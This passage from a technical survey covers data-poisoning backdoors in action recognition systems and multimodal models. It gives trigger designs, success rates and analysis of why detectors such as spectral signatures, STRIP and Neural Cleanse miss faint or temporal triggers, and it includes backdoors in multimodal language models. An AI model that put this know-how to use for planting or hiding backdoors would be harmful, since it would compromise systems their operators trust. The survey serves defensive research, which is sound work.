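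The flow network predicted the target class in only 15.2% of tests. In at least 39.5% of tests, therefore, the colour network must have shifted the averaged prediction to the target class even though the flow network predicted another class. Flow provided some protection, but averaging the two networks' outputs removed much of it.

The way software estimates flow helps to explain why the patch transferred poorly. Let I be the brightness at a point, Iₓ and I_y its rates of change across and down the picture, and Iₜ its rate of change over time. If a moving point keeps the same brightness, its horizontal and vertical speeds u and v satisfy

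Iₓu + I_yv + Iₜ = 0.

If a patch stays still and never changes, Iₜ = 0, so the estimated speed is zero whatever the patch looks like. The flow input then contains none of the patch's detail that a colour network could learn. The optimised patch does change from frame to frame, but not in a way that resembles movement. Zhao and colleagues used a flow algorithm that favours smooth motion, which probably removed much of the resulting noise. Their own, more general explanation is that colour and flow are largely independent, so a patch optimised for one is less effective in the other.

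A trigger designed for motion might not have this weakness. A clearly visible pattern that always slid across the picture at the same speed would produce similar flow in every clip, so a flow network could learn it. The moving pattern from Li and colleagues might be too faint for this, because the estimated flow would mostly follow stronger edges in the scene. Nobody appears to have tested it on a flow network.

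Changes to a video's frames can also mislead a flow network. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (2020) made adversarial videos to fool a colour network, using the motion in each video to shape the noise. When a separate flow network received flow calculated from those videos, its accuracy on Something-Something V2 fell from 40.6% to 12.4%. That attack only had to cause some error, whereas a backdoor must make the network predict one chosen class.

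The flow network can also be more accurate than the colour network. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) cites an early two-stream model in which flow alone reached 83.7% accuracy on UCF-101 and colour alone reached 73.0%. A motion trigger in such a model might do more damage than a colour trigger. Researchers still combine the two inputs, as in *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification* (2026), but no one seems to have tested poisoning on this newer kind of model.

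### Work on text and shared features since 2025

Later research has mostly moved away from classifiers that combine sound and video. On data poisoning of video models, the 2025 survey by Kapoor and colleagues discusses only the 2020 and 2023 studies of action recognition. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) focuses particularly on large language models that accept sound and video.

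When text is one of the inputs, the backdoor often depends mainly on the text. Han and colleagues found this in 2024 with models that answer questions about pictures. After they altered 1% of the training set, a trigger word in the question succeeded in 100% of tests on all five models, while a coloured square in the picture failed completely on four of them. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) also found text triggers much more reliable than image triggers in newer vision-language models. Its experiments did not update the vision encoder during training, which may have made image triggers harder to learn.

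*When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in models that generate images from a picture and a written prompt. Altering both inputs worked no better than altering the text alone, and the image trigger succeeded only where the text trigger already did. But when Han and colleagues attacked a classifier for social media posts, altering the picture worked better than altering the text.

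A text trigger is less useful against an ordinary action classifier, which receives no text at test time, but it could be more useful against video search. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, the attacker added a trigger to varied captions and paired them with pictures of one class, so that any search containing the trigger would return that class. An uploader to a collection like HowTo100M might try something similar by saying an unusual word in many videos. *BadVideo* poisoned models that generate video from text, but had to alter 20% of the training set to exceed 80% success on every target.

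In models with a shared feature space, an attacker may be able to poison one type of input and activate the backdoor through another. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) attacked the connector, a small network that converts features from pictures, sound and other inputs into a form a language model can use. They used one example from a single type of input, plus 49 variants of it, to train the connector to link a small region of the feature space to a chosen answer. They then perturbed other types of input until the resulting features reached that region. Most of these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

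*Under the Skin* (2026) describes a related attack on a model that already has a backdoor. An attacker who knows the original trigger can construct a new one for a different input without changing the model. In both attacks, turning off the input that carried the original poison would not remove the backdoor. But the attacker has to optimise the new input. The connector attack also requires the attacker to supply part of the model, which an uploader can't do.

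### Late fusion as a defence

Hammoud and colleagues suggest late fusion for a customer who pays someone else to train the most expensive network and trains the others in-house. This would have been a poor choice on Kinetics-Sounds, where unpoisoned late fusion was 4.5 percentage points less accurate than early fusion and 1.2 points less accurate than the video network alone. If the outside trainer had poisoned the video network, the attack would still have succeeded in 63% to 75% of tests.

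Averaging probabilities instead of logits would limit the poisoned network's influence, and adding a third, clean input would help outweigh it. The study did not test either change.

Instead of averaging the inputs, Yang and colleagues trained a small extra network to recognise when one input disagreed with the other two, and the model then gave that input less weight. Under the adversarial attacks that had reduced accuracy to zero, the new model reached 16.8% to 22.1% accuracy, compared with 31.4% on clean videos. Leaving out the attacked input would have given 21.9% to 25.6%, but a real user wouldn't know which one to omit.

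The method struggles with ordinary footage, in which sound and picture often don't match closely. The extra network correctly recognised only 66.8% of unaltered clips as consistent. The researchers also tested it only with three inputs. With only two, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which input to trust. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses a related idea to look for poisoned pairs of images and captions before training is complete. Its defence reduced the success rate of the most difficult attack variant it tested to 11%.

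All these defences become much weaker if the same person controls every input. An uploader supplies the picture and the sound in one file, and in HowTo100M often the caption as well, so they can put a trigger in both the picture and the soundtrack without uploading more videos. When Hammoud and colleagues poisoned both inputs, late fusion failed in more than 99% of tests. An uploader who can't change the labels would probably succeed less often, but late fusion would still have no clean input to counter the trigger.

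A developer could restore some independence between the sound and video networks by training the sound network on recordings from a different collection. The uploader's sound trigger would then never enter that network's training data, and for the attack to work, the video network's prediction would have to outweigh the sound network's. Optical flow can't provide the same separation because whoever supplies the frames also determines the flow.

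## Skeletons, radar, wearables and event cameras

Unlike optical flow, radar and wristband readings don't depend on the video frames. Researchers have poisoned several different action recognition systems that use such sensors. Most of these systems use only one sensor, so they can't use a camera to correct mistakes.

Some attacks use a physical trigger, a real object or movement that the sensor records. An attacker who can't edit the data on its way to the model may still be able to carry the object or make the movement.

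| Sensor | What the model receives | Who supplies the training data | Could a person spot a poisoned example? | Physical trigger tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | Positions of about 25 joints in each frame | Recruited volunteers | A wrong label, yes; an added movement, probably not | Yes, body movements |
| Radar | Maps of the distance and direction of reflections | The operator, public datasets or individual users | Hardly, even if the label is wrong | Yes, metal reflectors |
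| Wearable | Acceleration and rotation, often 50 times a second | Small groups of volunteers, sometimes with synthetic data added | Sitting labelled as jogging, perhaps; sitting labelled as standing, hardly | No |
| Event camera | Brightness changes at each pixel, counted in short time steps | Public datasets or outside contributors | A change in timing, only if the person plays the recording | Yes, flashing light |

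### A body movement as the trigger

A skeleton recording lists the three-dimensional position of each joint in every frame. With 25 joints, a 64-frame recording contains 64 × 25 × 3 = 4,800 numbers, while a video clip of the same length has about 3.2 million pixels. Some systems estimate the joint positions with a depth camera such as Microsoft's Kinect, and others use a neural network to estimate them from ordinary video. *BadHMP* (2024) mentions backdoor attacks on such networks, so an attacker could poison either the network that estimates the joints or the model that recognizes the action.

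Zhao and colleagues suspected in 2020 that video was hard to attack because the input is large. In *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024), Zheng, Yu and colleagues argue nearly the opposite about skeletons, which have so few joints that a change is hard to hide. People also quickly notice unnatural motion. A small jerk in one joint can look wrong, while a larger movement involving several joints can look normal.

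They therefore used whole movements as triggers: nodding, bending sideways and crossing the hands in front of the body. They used software to add the movement to existing recordings, so that a person who was saluting also bent sideways. They varied its speed and size because no two people bend the same way. They assumed an attacker who supplies part of the training data but doesn't know which model the victim will use.

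NTU RGB+D, one of the three datasets, has 56,880 recordings of 60 actions by 40 volunteers. The target class was "drink water". The table gives attack success rates in percent for bending sideways. The first model is a transformer, and the second and third are graph networks, which pass information between connected joints.

| Model | Wrong labels, 0.5% of whole training set | Correct labels, 50% of target class | Wrong labels, 2% of whole training set | The same 2% models, tested on new Kinect recordings |
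|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperformer | 85.4 | 69.0 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| CTR-GCN | 82.0 | 65.9 | 89.9 | 88.7 |
| INFO-GCN | 88.0 | 66.6 | 99.2 | 90.0 |

Clean accuracy stayed close to the unpoisoned models' 90% to 91%.

These results help show whether attacks succeed because of wrong labels or because of large numbers of altered clips, which the 2020 and 2023 video studies left open. With 60 classes of similar size, half of the target class is about 0.8% of the whole set. The attack with correct labels therefore altered more recordings than the attack in the first column. It still succeeded less often, even though the researchers had also perturbed its recordings to make the real action harder to learn. Wrong labels clearly matter here, independently of the number of altered examples.

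Like the 2023 video attack, the 2% attack would make the target class suspiciously large. An average class makes up 1.7% of the dataset, so the mislabelled recordings would more than double the size of "drink water".

Nodding was a weaker trigger. With wrong labels, its success rate against Hyperformer rose from 14.7% when the researchers altered 0.1% of the training set to 98.6% when they altered 5%. With correct labels, it rose from 52.2% with 30% of the target class altered to 65.7% with 90% altered. Zhao and colleagues' optimised patch became less effective when more than 70% of a class was altered, but the body movements' success rate kept rising. On a larger, 120-action version of the dataset, nodding with correct labels succeeded in at most 38.8% of tests on the same model.

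For the physical tests, Zheng and colleagues used a Kinect to record people performing the trigger movements, then tested the recordings on models trained with wrong labels on 1% or 2% of each dataset. At 2%, the attack's success rate exceeded 85% in 14 of the 27 combinations of movement, model and dataset. It never reached that level with nodding, where it fell as low as 49.6%. A real nod may be too small for the sensor to record clearly, or may differ too much from the simulated one. The researchers did not use these recordings to test the attack with correct labels.

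A reviewer watching the altered recordings as moving stick figures could notice a wrong label but would have little reason to suspect an extra bend. Zheng and colleagues found small differences in the distribution of joint angles before and after poisoning, but that comparison doesn't measure what a viewer would notice.

The result also matters for ordinary video because a real movement remains visible after compression and resizing, and it can last through many sampled frames. An uploader could record it without editing the file. The skeleton experiments don't show whether a video model would learn such a trigger, since video includes clothes, objects and scenery that a skeleton leaves out. People also bend sideways in everyday life, which could activate the trigger by accident. Clean accuracy suggests that this was rare in these datasets, but a camera in a gym would record far more bending.

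### Metal reflectors and radar

A radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections. Suppose the frequency of the outgoing signal rises at a steady rate γ. The echo from a hand at distance d returns after 2d/c seconds, where c is the speed of light. By then the outgoing frequency has risen by

2γd/c,

so the radar can calculate the distance from the difference between the two frequencies. Several antennas receive each echo at slightly different times, which reveals its direction. Software combines these measurements into a heatmap, a picture of how strongly each distance and direction reflects. A gesture becomes a series of heatmaps, which a CNN and an LSTM can process like the frames of a video.

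In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues used a small piece of metal on the attacker's body as the trigger. The attacker contributes recordings to the training set and knows what type of model the victim uses, but can't change anything on the victim's computer. Three people recorded 8,640 examples of six hand gestures, such as pushing, pulling and swiping left. An unpoisoned model recognised 99.4% of its test examples.

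Their main tests used a poisoning rate of 40%, but the paper doesn't specify whether this is a share of one gesture's recordings or of the whole training set. A share of one gesture's recordings is more likely, because the set had only about 1,150 recordings of each gesture, which is less than 40% of the whole. The attacker would then have altered about 460 recordings, or 7% of the set. Each altered recording had the wrong label and contained the reflector in 8 of its 32 heatmaps.

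| Real gesture → target class | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Push → pull | over 80% | about 95% |
| Left swipe → right swipe | over 80% | about 90% |
| Push → right swipe | over 60% | over 90% |
| Push → anticlockwise turn | over 70% | over 90% |

These results are averages over 30 training runs. The attack worked better when the two gestures followed the same path in opposite directions. A pull resembles a push in most individual heatmaps, so the trigger has less ordinary evidence to override. But an operator who expected 99% accuracy might notice the drop on clean gestures.

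Bi and colleagues ran the attack in a different room from the one where they had recorded the original training data. Hiding the metal reflector under clothing only reduced the success rate from 84% to 82%, because radar waves pass through fabric. The rate fell to 48% when they chose neither the best position for the reflector nor the best heatmaps to alter.

The reflector may also have confused the model in ways unrelated to the backdoor. When the attacker made a push gesture and wanted the model to classify it as "right swipe", the model was wrong in about 85% of tests but answered "right swipe" in only a little over 60%. Bi and colleagues don't report how an unpoisoned model classified gestures with the reflector present, so it is hard to separate the effect of poisoning from ordinary errors.

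Poisoned radar data is harder to check by eye than mislabelled video, because the heatmaps of a push and a pull both look like moving smudges and the reflector changes them only subtly. Few public radar recordings exist, so an operator may also have to accept data from strangers.

### Flipped labels and a vote among neighbours

An attacker can also damage a radar model without a trigger, by changing labels to lower its overall accuracy. In *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested this on 10,650 recordings of the same six gestures by 25 volunteers. They used 6,300 for training and tested the models in a room that the training data didn't include.

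Supervised contrastive training moves the features of two recordings closer together if they have the same label, and further apart if their labels differ. In one comparison using clean labels, it reached 97.9% accuracy, while ordinary training reached 96.4%. But a wrong label harms contrastive training more directly. If a push is labelled as a pull, for example, training moves its features closer to those of real pulls.

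Randomly flipping 20% of all training labels lowered both models' accuracy to around 70%, and the contrastive model deteriorated faster as the share of flipped labels increased. Swapping labels between similar gestures, such as push and pull, did less damage than random flips. Such swaps could still appeal to an attacker because the errors look like honest mistakes.

One defence against false labels in gesture datasets starts by training the model without labels, so that false ones can't affect the first features it learns. The 250 recordings with the most similar features then vote on each recording's label. The program compares the winning label with the supplied one, and trains on the recordings whose labels appear reliable. It also uses the features to find more pairs of recordings that probably show the same gesture. The method doesn't need a separate set of trusted examples.

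The defended model kept more than 90% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped, whichever flipping method the attacker used. With random flips, it stayed above 90% even when 80% of the labels were wrong. This can happen because random flips spread the wrong labels across the other gestures. Suppose all 250 neighbours of a recording really show a push. If 80% have random wrong labels, about 50 still have the label "push", and each of the other five gestures gets about 40, so "push" is still the most common label.

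Consistently relabelling one action as another is more dangerous than flipping labels at random. If an attacker relabelled 60% of 250 pushes as pulls, 150 would be labelled "pull" and only 100 "push", so most of the labels would be wrong in the same way. Singha and colleagues tested such fixed changes only up to 40%, but even these caused more errors than random flips did.

When no labels had been poisoned, the defence raised accuracy to 98.8%, probably by discarding poor recordings. Its performance against a backdoor is unknown. Recordings with the same reflector might have similar features, in which case the vote would confirm their false label. In a clean-label attack, the labels are already correct, so the vote would have no wrong labels to correct.

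### Phones, watches and synthetic motion

Phones and watches contain accelerometers, which measure acceleration along three axes, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Software cuts the readings into short windows for the model. In UCI HAR, a dataset that 30 people recorded with a smartphone, each window covers 2.56 seconds. At 50 readings per second, that gives 128 readings of nine values each.

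Many of these datasets come from very few people. Two volunteers recorded one hand-gesture dataset, and four recorded Opportunity, a dataset of everyday activities. If each contributed equally, one dishonest participant would control half of the hand-gesture data or a quarter of Opportunity, a far larger share than any uploader could supply of Kinetics.

Developers sometimes make up for the shortage with synthetic recordings, which gives an attacker another way to poison the training data. *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih, 2026) describes an attack on the generator that produces these recordings, which turns random noise into motion data that fits a written description. The attacker can influence the generator's training and supply misleading descriptions, so it learns to produce recordings that plant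 a backdoor in the classifier trained on them.

The paper gives a poisoning rate of 10% but doesn't specify whether this is a share of the whole set or of one class. It reports success rates above 80%. On Skoda, a dataset of car assembly work, the average rose from 60% to 90% when the classifier had 20 training examples of an activity instead of five. The loss in ordinary performance varied. The table shows this as an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of an activity's examples that the model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

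| Dataset | F1 score without poisoning | F1 score with poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Skoda | 0.986 | 0.961 |
| Hand gestures | 0.949 | 0.901 |
| Opportunity | 0.933 | 0.873 |

This is weaker evidence than the skeleton and radar results. At test time the attacker must run the victim's sensor data through the generator, so the trigger isn't physical. Briston and colleagues also didn't test the altered data on an unpoisoned classifier.

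Such a test is particularly important for wearable data, because attacks that alter sensor inputs can have a high success rate without any poisoning. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, trained activity classifiers only on clean data and then altered the test inputs. They call this a backdoor attack, but without poisoned training data, the altered inputs are adversarial examples. On UCI HAR, small changes tailored to each input succeeded in 97% of tests, and even random noise counted as a success in 67%.

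Chathoth and Lee's attacker has to intercept the readings before they reach the classifier. Neither study tested a trigger that a person could produce by moving. An unusual movement should in principle work, as bending sideways did with skeleton data, because the sensor would record it.

Wrong labels are hard to spot in raw numbers, especially for similar activities. In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to find and correct wrong labels. They changed the labels of short phone and watch recordings of volunteers, taken from three datasets. Without examples, GPT-3.5 failed to detect that a recording of someone climbing stairs was labeled "downstairs". Given one example of each activity, GPT-4 and Gemini detected and corrected every wrong label.

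Those perfect scores are weak evidence of detection ability, because every recording in the test had a wrong label and a model that always answered "poisoned" would also have scored 100%. Correcting the label is harder to do by luck, but Mithsara and colleagues don't show how often the models would have changed correct labels. In a dataset with few poisoned examples, false alarms could do more damage than the attack.

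### Changing only when events happen

An event camera records each event as a pixel's position, the time and whether the pixel became brighter or darker. For the clean-label attack in *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño and colleagues divided each recording into 16 time steps and counted the events at each pixel in each step.

The trigger moves events between time steps but keeps each pixel's total the same, so a reviewer who looked only at the totals would see no difference. Anyone who played the recording could see the change, because in the strongest version the whole gesture happens in a single time step.

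The models were spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons build up a charge and fire when it passes a threshold. Part of the charge leaks away at each step, so whether a neuron fires depends on how close together its inputs arrive. Suppose half the charge leaks away at each step, the threshold is 1 and a neuron receives two inputs of 0.7. If they arrive in consecutive steps, the charge reaches 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05 and the neuron fires. With one empty step between them, the charge reaches only 0.175 + 0.7 = 0.875, which is too low for the neuron to fire.

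Only one of the three datasets, DVS-Gesture, shows human actions. The table gives its results with half of the target class altered, which is about 4% of the 1,176 training recordings. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Change in timing | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned → poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | All events in one step | 78 → 77 | 84 |
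| Convolutional | Events moved towards the start | 78 → 77 | 73 |
| Convolutional | All events shifted equally | 78 → 77 | 2 |
| Transformer | All events in one step | 93 → 70 | 100 |
| Transformer | Events moved towards the start | 93 → 67 | 53 |
| Transformer | All events shifted equally | 93 → 68 | 3 |

The attack on the transformer always succeeded, but clean accuracy fell by 23 percentage points, which any buyer who tested the model would notice. The backdoor itself probably didn't cause the drop, because accuracy fell just as far when the equal shift failed to plant one. Errors on the target gesture can't explain all of it either, because with 11 gestures of similar frequency, getting every clean example of one gesture wrong would lower accuracy by only about nine points. Riaño and colleagues don't explain the drop. On event recordings of CIFAR-10 pictures, clean accuracy fell by 7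 to 14 points.

Shifting all the events equally keeps most of the gaps between them, which may be why it hardly worked. The networks seem to have learned the unusual bunching of events, not just their position in the recording. The poisoning was also necessary, at least on the third dataset, where an unpoisoned convolutional network assigned at most 1.2% of the retimed handwritten digits to the target class.

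Software can easily detect the bunching. The researchers compared the share of events in each time step with that in clean recordings. With a false alarm rate of 1%, this check detected every recording altered by the first two methods and 93% to 94% of those with an equal shift. An attacker who knew about the check might design a less obvious change, but the researchers did not test this.

This timing trigger exists only in edited files. The earlier *Flashy Backdoor* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2024) used flashing light as a physical trigger and recorded new gestures with a real event camera while the light was present. It reports success rates of up to 100% with high clean accuracy. Its attacks used wrong labels, as did the radar attack and the Kinect tests. The evidence for physical triggers with these sensors therefore comes from attacks that changed labels, while the clean-label results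 come from edited data.

### A camera combined with another sensor

Bi and colleagues suggest defending radar systems by adding a camera or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They didn't test a combination, and they warn that attackers could poison the added sensors too. A limited search of research preprints found no study of poisoning in action recognition systems that combine a camera with radar or motion sensors, though one may exist. Experiments on single sensors can't show whether combining them would work as a defence.

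The closest evidence on combining sensors comes from video with sound. Hammoud and colleagues found that late fusion weakened an attack on only one of the two inputs, while early fusion did not. Radar could behave differently because it records the same movement as the camera, whereas a soundtrack may have little to do with the action.

How much a second sensor helps probably depends on the trigger. Metal hidden under clothing changes the radar signal but is invisible to a camera, so an unpoisoned camera network could override the radar network's wrong answer. A sideways bend would appear in the video, the skeleton, the radar heatmaps and the readings from a wearable sensor. If the training data linked that movement to one action, all the networks could learn the same false rule, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look more reliable.

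The sensors also share their labels. If an attacker labels a push as a pull, the camera network trains on the false label too, even though nobody has altered its footage. But a reviewer who can't read a radar heatmap could watch the matching video and see that the label is wrong. Recording video alongside the other sensors could therefore help protect the training data, even if the finished system never uses a camera.

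## Finding poisoned clips and backdoored models

A developer can look for poisoning in the training clips, in the finished model or in the videos the model receives during use. Researchers have methods for all three, but most were designed for still images. Results on action recognition vary widely. One method removed 28 of 30 poisoned clips in a 2020 study, while a similar method found none in several tests in 2023. Much of the difference comes from how many clips the attacker altered and how visible the trigger was.

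### Why inspection costs more

One person could watch all of UCF-101 in about 27 hours. Working 2,000 hours a year, the same person would need most of a year to watch the 1,800 hours of Kinetics-700-2020, 67 years for HowTo100M and 380 years for InternVid. Looking at a million photographs for one second each would take the same person seven weeks.

Reviewers watching clips can also catch only what is visible, and standard measures of visibility can mislead. Li and colleagues compared altered frames with the originals on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. A white square in the corner averaged 0.987, slightly higher than their own faint moving pattern at 0.983, because the square left most of the picture untouched. In the worst-affected part of the frame, the square scored 0.173 and the pattern 0.972. They reported no tests with human viewers, so it is unclear how often a careful reviewer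 would notice either one.

Automatic searches for backdoor triggers are also larger for video. Trigger inversion looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every input to one class. For a colour photograph, the pattern has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. For a 32-frame clip, it has 32 times as many (4,816,896), and the defender has to repeat the search for every class.

Hammoud and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation and be too hard to solve, and didn't try it. But Zhao and colleagues had already run such a search on I3D in 2020, using a consumer graphics card. Li and colleagues ran three versions of it in 2023, though only on the first ten of UCF-101's 101 classes, which included the real target class. A defender who picked ten classes at random would have about a 10% chance of including the target class.

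### How the defences work

**Spectral signatures** is a way of searching the training set one class at a time. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its features for each clip in the class. If φ(x) is the list of features for clip x, μ is the class average and v is the direction in which the features vary most, the clip's score is

((φ(x) − μ) · v)².

The defender removes the clips with the highest scores and retrains the model. This works if poisoned clips stand out from the rest of their class. The defender also has to decide how many clips to remove.

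**Activation clustering** uses the same kind of features but divides each class's clips into two groups. If the groups are far enough apart, the defender treats the smaller one as poisoned, which assumes that most clips in the class are clean.

**STRIP** checks videos while the model is in use. It blends the incoming video with many clean ones and runs the model on each blend. Predictions vary for an ordinary video, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target class, assuming it survives the blending. STRIP measures this variety as entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. With 101 classes, entropy is about 4.6 if all are equally likely and about 0.1 if one has a probability of 99%.

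**Trigger inversion** needs the model and some clean clips, but not the training set. For each class t, Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, looks for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

the average of L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ|m|,

where m determines which pixels the pattern covers, |m| is the total area covered and λ sets the penalty for a large area. A backdoored class should need an unusually small mask. Suppose five classes need masks of 900, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 200 pixels. The median is 1,000, and the typical distance from it (the median of the five distances) is 100. The last class is 800 away, which gives it an anomaly index of 8. Defenders usually treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

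**Pruning** removes neurons that stay inactive on clean clips, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. In **distillation**, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on trusted clips, then trains the suspect model to match the copy's internal features. This should weaken the suspect model's response to the trigger.

**Separated training**, like the defence for radar gestures, starts without labels. The developer trains the backbone on the clips alone, then trains a classifier on top, and finally fine-tunes the whole model using only the labels that look reliable.

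### What the three main studies found

| | Zhao and colleagues | Hammoud and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | I3D | I3D | SlowFast |
| Dataset | UCF-101 | UCF-101; Kinetics-Sounds for pruning | UCF-101 |
| Share of whole training set altered | 0.3% | 10% | 20% |
| Labels of altered clips | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Triggers | Optimised patch | Image-style triggers, ordinary faults | Image-style triggers, pattern spread over time |
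| Spectral signatures | Removed 28 of 30 poisoned clips and 2 of 71 clean ones | Not tested | Not tested |
| Activation clustering | Not tested | Found 34% of clips with image-style triggers, none with lag or blur | Found 0–35% with image-style triggers, none with the temporal pattern |
| STRIP | Not tested | Detected a patch and a frequency change, missed the faults | Caught 93.5% of patches and 25.7% of temporal patterns |
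| Trigger inversion | Missed the backdoor | Judged too costly | Flagged most image-style triggers, missed the temporal pattern |
| Pruning | Not tested | Failed | Stopped one of six triggers |
| Distillation | Not tested | Not tested | Stopped two of six triggers |
| Separated training | Not tested | Not tested | Failed, with a large loss of accuracy |

Zhao and colleagues' own result with spectral signatures suggests that their attack isn't resistant to detection, contrary to their claim. After the defence, only two of the 71 clips left in the target class were poisoned. That is under 3%, and in their other tests the attack became much weaker when less than 20% of the class was poisoned. They point out that the attack can exceed 40% success with less than 1% of the data poisoned, but the whole target class makes up only about 1% of UCF-101. They don't report retraining the model on the remaining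 clips, which would have shown whether the attack still worked.

The defence had an advantage in that test because it removed exactly 30 clips, the number the researchers had altered. A maintainer wouldn't know that number, and removing 30 clips from an unpoisoned class of the same size would discard almost a third of the good examples. The defence also seems to have relied on the patch to detect the altered clips. When the researchers perturbed 30 clips but left out the patch, the method removed only 12 of them, and random removal would have caught about nine.

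### Too much poison for the method

Activation clustering did much worse. It found none of the clips with a white square and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean clips. This was probably because the 2023 attacks broke its main assumption, that the smaller group of clips in a class is the poisoned one. Mislabelled clips far outnumbered genuine ones in the target class that Li and colleagues poisoned, so the smaller group could hardly have contained most of the poison.

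Hammoud and colleagues detected 33.8% of the clips poisoned with a patch, perhaps because they compared the groups with clean test clips instead of relying on group size. This still wouldn't have helped a developer much. Out of 1,000 poisoned and 9,000 clean clips, their version would have removed about 340 poisoned and 1,260 clean ones, lowering the poisoned share from 10% to 8%. When the trigger was frame lag or motion blur, it removed 13% of the clean clips and none of the poisoned ones. They didn't test clustering on compression damage.

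Image experiments also suggest that poison is harder to find when there is a lot of it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed backdoor defences and tested some of them. After they cleaned CIFAR-100 with the spectral signatures defence, attacks still succeeded 41% of the time on average when the attacker had altered 0.5% of the training set, and 95% of the time when the attacker had altered 20%. If the attacker wrongly labels all the altered pictures as one class, that class contains roughly 250 altered pictures at the lower rate and 10,000 at the higher rate, alongside about 500 genuine ones. More poison also makes the attack itself stronger, so the failure of the defence may explain only part of the increase.

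Some detection methods look for a minority of unusual clips within a class. An attacker can defeat them by adding enough poisoned clips to outnumber the clean ones, but this makes the class suspiciously large. A clean-label attacker alters clips already in the class, so its size doesn't change, but the altered clips are a minority that spectral signatures can find.

### Faint triggers and triggers that change over time

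The next table gives detection results from Li and colleagues. PT-RED and TABOR are two other forms of trigger inversion. All numbers except those for STRIP are anomaly indices for the real target class.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR | Caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 93.5% |
| Blended picture | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 96.8% |
| Stripes | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 98.8% |
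| Warping | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 | 24.5% |
| Frequency change in each frame | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 24.9% |
| Pattern spread over time | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 25.7% |

The paper attributes the temporal pattern's escape from STRIP to its spread across the whole video. The results don't support this, because warping and the frequency change escaped just as often, though both can appear in a single frame. All three are fainter than the triggers STRIP caught, so they may have disappeared when STRIP blended the clips.

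The trigger inversion results give the paper's explanation more support, since only the temporal pattern's index stayed below 2 in all three versions. But the frequency change nearly escaped detection too, with one index of 1.9. The paper reports no indices for the other nine classes or for an unpoisoned model, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

One study found that STRIP could not detect a frequency change, but Hammoud and colleagues found that it could. Their backdoor worked in 99.3% of tests, compared with 83.4% in the other study, and a stronger backdoor is more likely to keep working when STRIP blends the clip with others. They also used a different model.

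STRIP would raise many false alarms and require a lot of computation. Li and colleagues set it to allow false alarms on 15% of clean videos. At that setting, if a company received 10,000 videos a day and ten contained a white square, STRIP would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 1,500 clean videos. STRIP also has to run the model on every blend, and Riaño and colleagues used 100 blends for each recording.

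Neural Cleanse easily detected the white square but missed the patch that Zhao and colleagues had optimised on a clean model. Neural Cleanse runs a similar optimisation for every class, and it can probably find comparable patches for classes that nobody has poisoned, so the target class doesn't stand out.

### Repairing a model

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors. The last column of this table shows the results of fine-tuning the model on correctly labelled clips to which they added the trigger found by inversion. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

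| Trigger | No defence | Separated training | Distillation | Pruning | Fine-tuning with the found trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98.6 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 61.7 | 49.3 |
| Blended picture | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 92.9 | 84.9 |
| Stripes | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 22.9 |
| Warping | 95.3 | 50.1 | 2.1 | 89.7 | 1.1 |
| Frequency change in each frame | 83.4 | 68.7 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
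| Pattern spread over time | 97.9 | 97.3 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 97.9 |

No method worked on every trigger, and some damaged the model. When the trigger was a blended picture, distillation lowered clean accuracy from 83.3% to 64.5%, and the attack still succeeded. For the temporal pattern, fine-tuning with the trigger found by inversion left clean accuracy and attack success exactly the same, perhaps because the researchers skipped the fine-tuning after inversion flagged nothing.

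The test of separated training was unfair. To save computing time, Li and colleagues trained the backbone for only five passes, to predict how far a video had been rotated. They then trained the classifier for five more passes and left out the last stage, which is meant to filter out unreliable labels. Clean accuracy fell to between 22% and 47%. A large backbone that has learned from unlabelled video would be a better starting point, and many developers now have one. But the classifier would still train on the false labels unless the developer also filtered the labels.

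Hammoud and colleagues pruned the least active neurons until clean accuracy had dropped to chance, and the backdoors still worked. Li and colleagues pruned 10% of the neurons in one layer of SlowFast, which stopped the frequency-change backdoor. That backdoor was weaker than the one in the other study, and the models and datasets also differed, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the results.

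### Screening with multimodal models

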